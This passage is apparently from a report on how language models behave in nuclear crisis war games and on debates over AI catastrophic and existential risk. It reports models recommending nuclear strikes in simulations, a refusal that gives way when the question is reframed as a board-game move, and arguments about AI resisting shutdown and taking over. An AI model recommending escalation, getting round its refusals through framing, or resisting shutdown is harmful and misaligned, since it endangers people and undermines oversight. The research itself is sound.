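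A model that is cautious in a crisis may not be cooperative at other times. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. All eight models answered no at least 99% of the time when asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons.

### Why the two studies look so different

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't fully explain the gap between their results. Much of the gap arises because one study counted games and the other counted single answers. A small chance of nuclear use at each decision adds up over a game, just as a small chance of a false match adds up when face recognition software searches a long watchlist.

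Payne's games averaged about 31 choices across both sides. The highest rate of nuclear use in the benchmark was 1.9% per choice. If choices were independent, 45% of games of that length would include nuclear use at that rate, and 96% would at a rate of 10%. Real choices aren't independent, because one strike makes another more likely, but a low rate per choice can still produce a high rate per game.

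The goals also differed. Payne's models were trying to win territory from an opponent, while the benchmark had no score and ended after one answer. League and Dawson tested how much a goal matters in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), using a separate game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the models set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

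League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This could explain why models argue so fluently for escalation, but not why the same models avoided war in two of League and Dawson's three versions, so the goal seems to matter at least as much as the training data.

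### The effect of prompting in Japanese

Even the language a prompt is written in can change the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the same scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, in a contest for resources with Beta, which has none. It is given a history of nine rounds and makes one decision in the tenth and last. Launching destroys Beta and wins immediately, with no possible retaliation. The model is told that Alpha's leaders expect to win, but nothing about civilians or ethics.

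Each model faced each situation 30 times in each language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched much less often in Japanese unless Alpha was losing:

| Alpha's position | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level with Beta | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

When Alpha was winning easily, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese runs. But five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched at least two thirds of the time in every situation and language.

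Touchent also told Sonnet which language to reason in while Alpha was winning easily. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the prompt. But with an English prompt, telling Sonnet to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, a bigger change than translating the prompt into Japanese had made.

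Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries associations with suffering that English writing lacks. Sonnet did use moral terms more often in Japanese. But the models' reasoning almost never mentioned Hiroshima, and French also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was winning easily. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so small differences in wording could also have contributed. Whatever the explanation, a safety test in English may not show how a model will advise a government that works in another language.

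### What a game shows about advice in a real crisis

Models may escalate in a game because they are following the role they were given. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". Claude wrote in one game, "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now." Payne replies that the models played both sides and behaved very differently from one another under the same instructions. This is good evidence that models differ, but it does not show how often any of them would recommend a strike outside a game.

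Some models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but answered when the question became a move in a board game. The game therefore measured behavior that a direct question would have missed. Officials run exercises regularly and could easily frame a question the same way.

Most of the studies also don't compare the models with people, who can be aggressive in imaginary crises too. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that about 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so answers to hypothetical questions may be poor predictors of what people would do in office.

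*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. The models made similar choices to people at first but diverged in later rounds. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, which is very different from what happened in Payne's tournament.

Newer models may behave differently again. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which models were told that striking an enemy missile battery was the only way to save 1,000 of their own civilians, but would kill 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern, so a government can't assume that one model's results apply even to other models in the same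 family.

The tests are poor at estimating how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons, but better at showing which conditions can make it more likely to do so. GPT-5.2 escalated most when it faced a deadline, a losing position and a leader who insisted on winning, and a real crisis could easily involve all three. Armed forces should therefore test the exact system they plan to use, with its own instructions and documents, and ask every question many times.

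### Whether simulations can help strategists

Some researchers want to use models to study nuclear war because there have been so few crises to learn from. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulations, under varying conditions, of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider one in 2035. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, not when their survival was at stake, and they usually kept that use limited. Keay argues that such simulations can't predict a war but can show leaders many more ways one might develop.

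He reports that exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold for nuclear use. But he had given the model lessons from earlier war games with human players, and it may have been repeating them, so the match is weaker confirmation than an independent result would be.

Panda and Reddie object that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who would fight a nuclear war. They see more value in having models write scenarios, help human players think through an enemy's responses and search notes from the games for patterns. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) takes a middle position, using models to test theories of international relations without claiming that the models behave like human leaders.

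*AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) takes the strictest view, arguing that no open-ended war game that uses language models should inform military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case that outsiders can audit. In such a game, a model may both play a country and judge what its moves achieve, so a mistaken idea about war can become a fact inside the game. For now, the paper recommends using war games to look for weaknesses in the AI systems themselves, such as GPT-5.2's sharp change in behavior under a deadline.

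## Whether a catastrophe requires superhuman AI

A catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war doesn't require superhuman AI. A language model no cleverer than the officials who read its output can give them bad advice in a nuclear crisis, and a resulting war could kill hundreds of millions of people. It is much harder to see how existing systems could cause human extinction or permanent worldwide tyranny. Researchers disagree about how much today's AI adds to the chance of those outcomes, and about whether such remote dangers deserve attention while AI is already doing harm.

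### From AI to nuclear war and tyranny

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map causal links from the AI of 2022 and its near successors to six sources of existential catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and a stable repressive regime. The intermediate steps are AI's effects on power among states, companies and citizens, and its effects on information through social media and cyberattacks.

The route to nuclear war has several steps:

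1. Governments come to see AI as a contest they can't afford to lose. AI may also make cyberattacks easier, which adds to the mistrust.
2. The race takes money and attention away from other dangers and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate.
3. If the rivalry becomes military, a war between great powers becomes more likely.
4. One side may then strike first with nuclear weapons, especially if it has broken into the other's networks.
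5. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause worldwide famine, known as nuclear winter.

AI could lead to tyranny in fewer steps. It gives governments more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them, the law fails to keep up, and a repressive regime may become impossible to remove. AI could also contribute to a catastrophe through social media, where it chooses what people see. If it spreads falsehoods and makes voters more hostile to one another, parliaments find it harder to pass laws, and the public may ignore health advice in a pandemic.

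Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no probabilities for these links and compare factors by counting links instead. Tension between states affects five of the six sources of catastrophe and surveillance affects only one, so they tentatively rank tension as more important. They rightly call such comparisons speculative, since one strong link can matter more than five weak ones. The link from surveillance to permanent tyranny also leaves out the police and soldiers who would still have to enforce it. Because they mostly omit AI's benefits, the graph cannot show whether AI raises the total risk.

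Toby Ord's guesses in *The Precipice* (2020) give a rough sense of scale. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and thought that about a tenth of this risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. Great-power war therefore accounts for about 1/60 (1.7 percentage points). If AI made such a war 10% more likely, and the danger rose in proportion, then

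added existential risk = 1/60 × 1/10 = 1/600

That is more than Ord's figure for nuclear war as a direct cause of existential catastrophe (1 in 1,000), but only one-sixtieth of his figure for AI that escapes human control (1 in 10). The 10% assumed in the calculation is only an example, but the result shows that existing AI could be a serious risk factor even if superhuman AI is a far greater danger.

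Military AI could also contribute to a catastrophe more directly. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Matthijs Maas, Kayla Matteucci and Di Cooke thought that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, because armies couldn't make enough of them cheaply enough to rival existing weapons of mass destruction. Russia and Ukraine have since begun making drones by the million, so this limit is weaker than it was, although most of those drones have short ranges and human pilots. The researchers were more worried about AI in and around nuclear forces, and described six ways it could make escalation more likely. Their ranking still looks right, because the warheads already exist and AI would only have to contribute to a decision to use them.

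### How small harms might add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) considers a slower route to catastrophe than a single, recognisable disaster such as nuclear war. Its accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms weaken societies until a shock they would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with a decisive disaster caused by a superintelligent system.

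She borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, which engineers and climate scientists use to study how failures spread. A disturbance begins in one place, such as an error in an AI model, and spreads to whatever depends on it. It grows if its effects feed back on themselves, as when citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Beyond some threshold, even a small disturbance can suddenly change the whole system.

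The January 2025 revision of her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and disinformation hampers efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

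This story involves no superintelligent AI, but much of it goes beyond what AI can do in 2026. Its AI systems maintain and improve themselves, so few new jobs appear, and laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Losing 40% of jobs in 15 years would also be far faster than anything in the employment data. The last step has the least support, because although blackouts and wars would kill a great many people, Kasirzadeh doesn't show why the survivors could never rebuild.

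She addresses a version of this objection, that past civilisations collapsed without ruining humanity for good. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can spread. Covid-19 did reach nearly every country, but the same connections carried vaccines and money, and world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021.

A simple model shows what the accumulative hypothesis depends on. Suppose AI does a fixed amount of new damage to a society every year, and people repair a fixed share of whatever damage there is. The total then levels off at

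lasting damage = new damage each year / share repaired each year

If a society suffers 2 points of new damage a year and repairs 10% of its accumulated damage, the damage settles at 20 points. A society that collapses at 50 points would then survive a 25-point shock, which would raise the damage to 45. If it repaired only 5% a year, the damage would settle at 40 points, and the same shock would raise it to 65, causing collapse.

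AI did the same amount of harm each year in both cases. However many harms there are, they therefore lead to collapse only if they outpace repair or make it harder. Surveillance and censorship are the most worrying on this view because they obstruct the protests, journalism and elections through which people correct other mistakes. Financial markets are less worrying because regulators have improved defences against sudden crashes since 2010. Nobody has measured the rates of harm and repair for a whole society, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test and refine her hypothesis.

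CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, part of a textbook on AI safety, also holds that some of the biggest dangers come from the combined effects of many AI systems on markets, politics and culture. It cites Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies might stop serving people once they no longer depended on people's work. That could happen without any single system seizing power, but it would require AI that can replace most human labour, which existing AI can't do.

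### Why others worry mainly about superhuman AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make existential risk an academic subject, wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that even the worst wars and plagues were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He acknowledged that they were terrible for their victims, but argued that humanity had recovered and its long-term prospects had not changed. Ord makes a similar argument from the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans without ending European civilisation. People in several parts of the world also invented farming independently, so the survivors of a collapse could probably reinvent it.

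A hostile superintelligence would be different because it could overpower anyone who tried to stop it and prevent people from recovering. Bostrom argues that a machine doesn't become humane just by becoming more capable, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Kasirzadeh retells a thought experiment from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

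Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would get only one attempt at building superintelligence safely. Engineers can learn from the failures of weaker AI because they can switch it off and try again, but if a system able to kill everyone goes wrong, nobody will be left to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that present training methods can't reliably give an AI the goals its developers want. They therefore expect that building superintelligence with these methods would almost certainly end in disaster, a far more confident view than Ord's 1 in 10.

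*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) analyses the case for extinction as two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. The paper then classifies the ways humanity might survive. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks to object that this analysis leaves out harms that accumulate. The objection is sound, because AI that never became extremely powerful could still contribute to a collapse.

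RAND researchers looked more closely at what extinction would take. For *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. They couldn't rule out extinction, but found that it would be extremely hard to bring about, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. An AI would need to

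- have the aim of causing extinction;
- control key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- persuade people to help, or hide what it was doing;
- keep operating after the people who maintained it had died.

A trading program or face recognition system can do none of these things. But a disaster can be appalling without meeting so high a standard. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022 that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Scientists dispute how much smoke such a war would produce, and therefore how severe the famine would be.

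Tyranny is the hardest case for the argument that society would recover, because by definition it can't recover from a regime that nobody can ever remove. Anyone who doubts that existing AI could cause such a regime has to argue instead that AI can't yet do the work of the people the regime would depend on.

### The case for treating AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that talk of superintelligence draws attention to the wrong dangers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades as people learned to use it. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing, but they think the danger depends on how much power people give it, which companies can limit with familiar safeguards such as audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs.

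They call an AI takeover a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. They argue that nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement made now could tell us whether it will happen.

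Narayanan and Kapoor consider surveillance, inequality and authoritarianism far more important, because these arise from people using AI to pursue their own interests. The Industrial Revolution led to harsh working conditions and political upheaval without any machine having goals of its own. They think these harms from AI are unlikely to be existential but still extremely serious. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan advises worrying about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". He and Kapoor also distinguish their view from Kasirzadeh's, since her scenario relies heavily on attackers, while theirs requires only ordinary commercial behaviour.

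The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The group expects that, within two to ten years, AI will start improving itself so quickly that its present limits become irrelevant. It also disputes the claim that important professions adopt AI slowly, citing one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people started using AI without waiting for their institutions to approve.

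The group also criticizes the idea of a speculative risk. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. In early March 2020, some people dismissed the possibility of a covid pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China, but they would have done better to prepare.

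The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument here. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly take seriously the danger that AI might erode social trust, even though nobody has a precise model of how that would happen. Not knowing whether a risk is zero is a reason to investigate it. But this doesn't make a takeover likely, and the group's forecast depends heavily on rapid self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world just by improving its own design. For instance, a drug company with a brilliant AI still has to run trials. *AI is not normal technology* also objects that slow early effects wouldn't prove that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies.

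The original essay has a larger gap, because it explicitly leaves out military AI on the grounds that so much of it is secret. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that military AI is a cause for concern, but their ranking of dangers doesn't cover the way existing AI could most plausibly contribute to mass death. The AI Futures Project adds that the armed forces depend on models from civilian companies, so a military race would also affect how governments regulate those companies.

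### How their predictions fared in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, good forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, because world events involve so much chance, whereas chess rewards fast calculation.

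Results from 2026 cast doubt on the forecasting claim. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points.

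Earlier assessments disagreed about whether AI had caught up with the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which drew on four previous rounds of such contests, still put the professionals ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argued that AI had reached the top level, relying partly on people who said their bots were beating prediction markets and the stock market. Those reports are weak evidence, because people whose bots lose money have less reason to talk about them. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected that one widely cited claim of parity used a July 2024 snapshot of forecasters working largely alone, although teams do better.

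Wilson's comparison did use a team, so AI has caught up with a strong group of people but not clearly passed it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, AI and such groups should stay roughly level from now on. These contests don't test the claim about persuasion.

Their 2025 judgement that researchers were nowhere close to AI that could repeatedly improve itself has also held up badly. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Yet only a quarter of US businesses were using AI by December, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim that AI would change the economy slowly even if its abilities grew fast.

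### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who share this view say that stories about extinction make AI companies look powerful and distract politicians from people whom AI is already hurting, such as those whom police wrongly arrest after facial recognition misidentifies them. Some people who warn about extinction have encouraged the division between the two sides. Kasirzadeh quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that his concerns were different from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious".

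Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed headlines to a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity, and others described its present harms or its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

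This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about a parliament with little time for AI legislation or a foundation with a fixed budget, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what people worried about after reading headlines. The AI Futures Project offers some evidence about researchers. It says that papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic loss of control by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also estimates that Microsoft had more than 400 people working on responsible AI when all companies together employed about 125 on preventing such a loss of control. The estimate of 125 is a rough projection from 2022, but the true number would have to be much higher to support the charge of distraction.

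A policy that addresses one of these concerns can still worsen the other. If governments let only a few companies build powerful AI, a takeover may be easier to prevent, but power becomes more concentrated. Letting anyone download a powerful model spreads power more widely but makes the technology harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to make societies more resilient, for example by protecting a free press and strengthening cybersecurity. The AI Futures Project replies that rules for the largest companies and treaties between governments could reduce both dangers.

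The conflict between preventing catastrophe and preventing repression is sharpest in surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggested that if some invention made mass destruction easy for almost anyone, preventing it might require governments to watch everyone on Earth continuously. Such a system could stop a terrorist from killing millions, but it would also give a future dictator most of the information needed to find every opponent.

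### Causes, contributors and definitions

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's description of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". On that definition, decades of decline would become an existential catastrophe only at the moment recovery became impossible. Any large nuclear war would be a catastrophe if judged by deaths, but if only the permanent loss of humanity's future counts, the answer depends on whether the survivors could rebuild.

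Calling AI a contributor rather than a cause can also make its role sound smaller than it is. Suppose a false alarm starts a nuclear war only if three things happen:

risk = chance of a crisis × chance that leaders believe a false alarm × chance that they then launch

If these chances were 10%, 1% and 20%, the risk would be 0.02%. AI that raised the middle figure to 1.5% would raise the risk by half, to 0.03%, even if AI played no part in building the weapons or starting the crisis. Governments could more than cancel this increase by halving the chance of either a crisis or a launch.

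Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as an amplifier of existing problems is therefore close to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's idea of a risk factor. They differ mainly over how bad the result could be, which depends on how well societies recover from damage. History is only a partial guide to this, because no society has had to recover from a large nuclear war.

### What each catastrophe would still need

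Existing AI is much closer to making some of these outcomes possible than others. The table compares what existing AI can do with what each catastrophe would require, and does not estimate how likely each one is.

| Route | What present systems can do | What the catastrophic version would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Reduce hiring in some office jobs | AI that replaces workers in most occupations faster than they can find other work |
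| Financial collapse | Speed up a sell-off or spread one error among many firms | Much more control over trading and lending, together with heavy debts and a failed rescue |
| Permanent tyranny | Identify opponents and read messages cheaply | Machines that replace most police and soldiers, and systems that keep a regime in power after its leaders die |
| Disarming nuclear attack | Speed up the search for missile sites and slightly improve sonar | Reliable tracking of almost every launcher and submarine at once, though a false belief in it could be enough to start an arms race |
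| Nuclear war by mistake | Contribute to a false alarm, a wrong target or bad advice | No further ability, only leaders who act on the error |
| Gradual collapse | Add to several harms at once | Damage that outpaces repair in many countries, then a shock from which they can't recover |
| Extinction caused by AI itself | Write software, break into some computers and deceive people in tests | The aim of killing everyone, control of key physical systems and the ability to operate without people |
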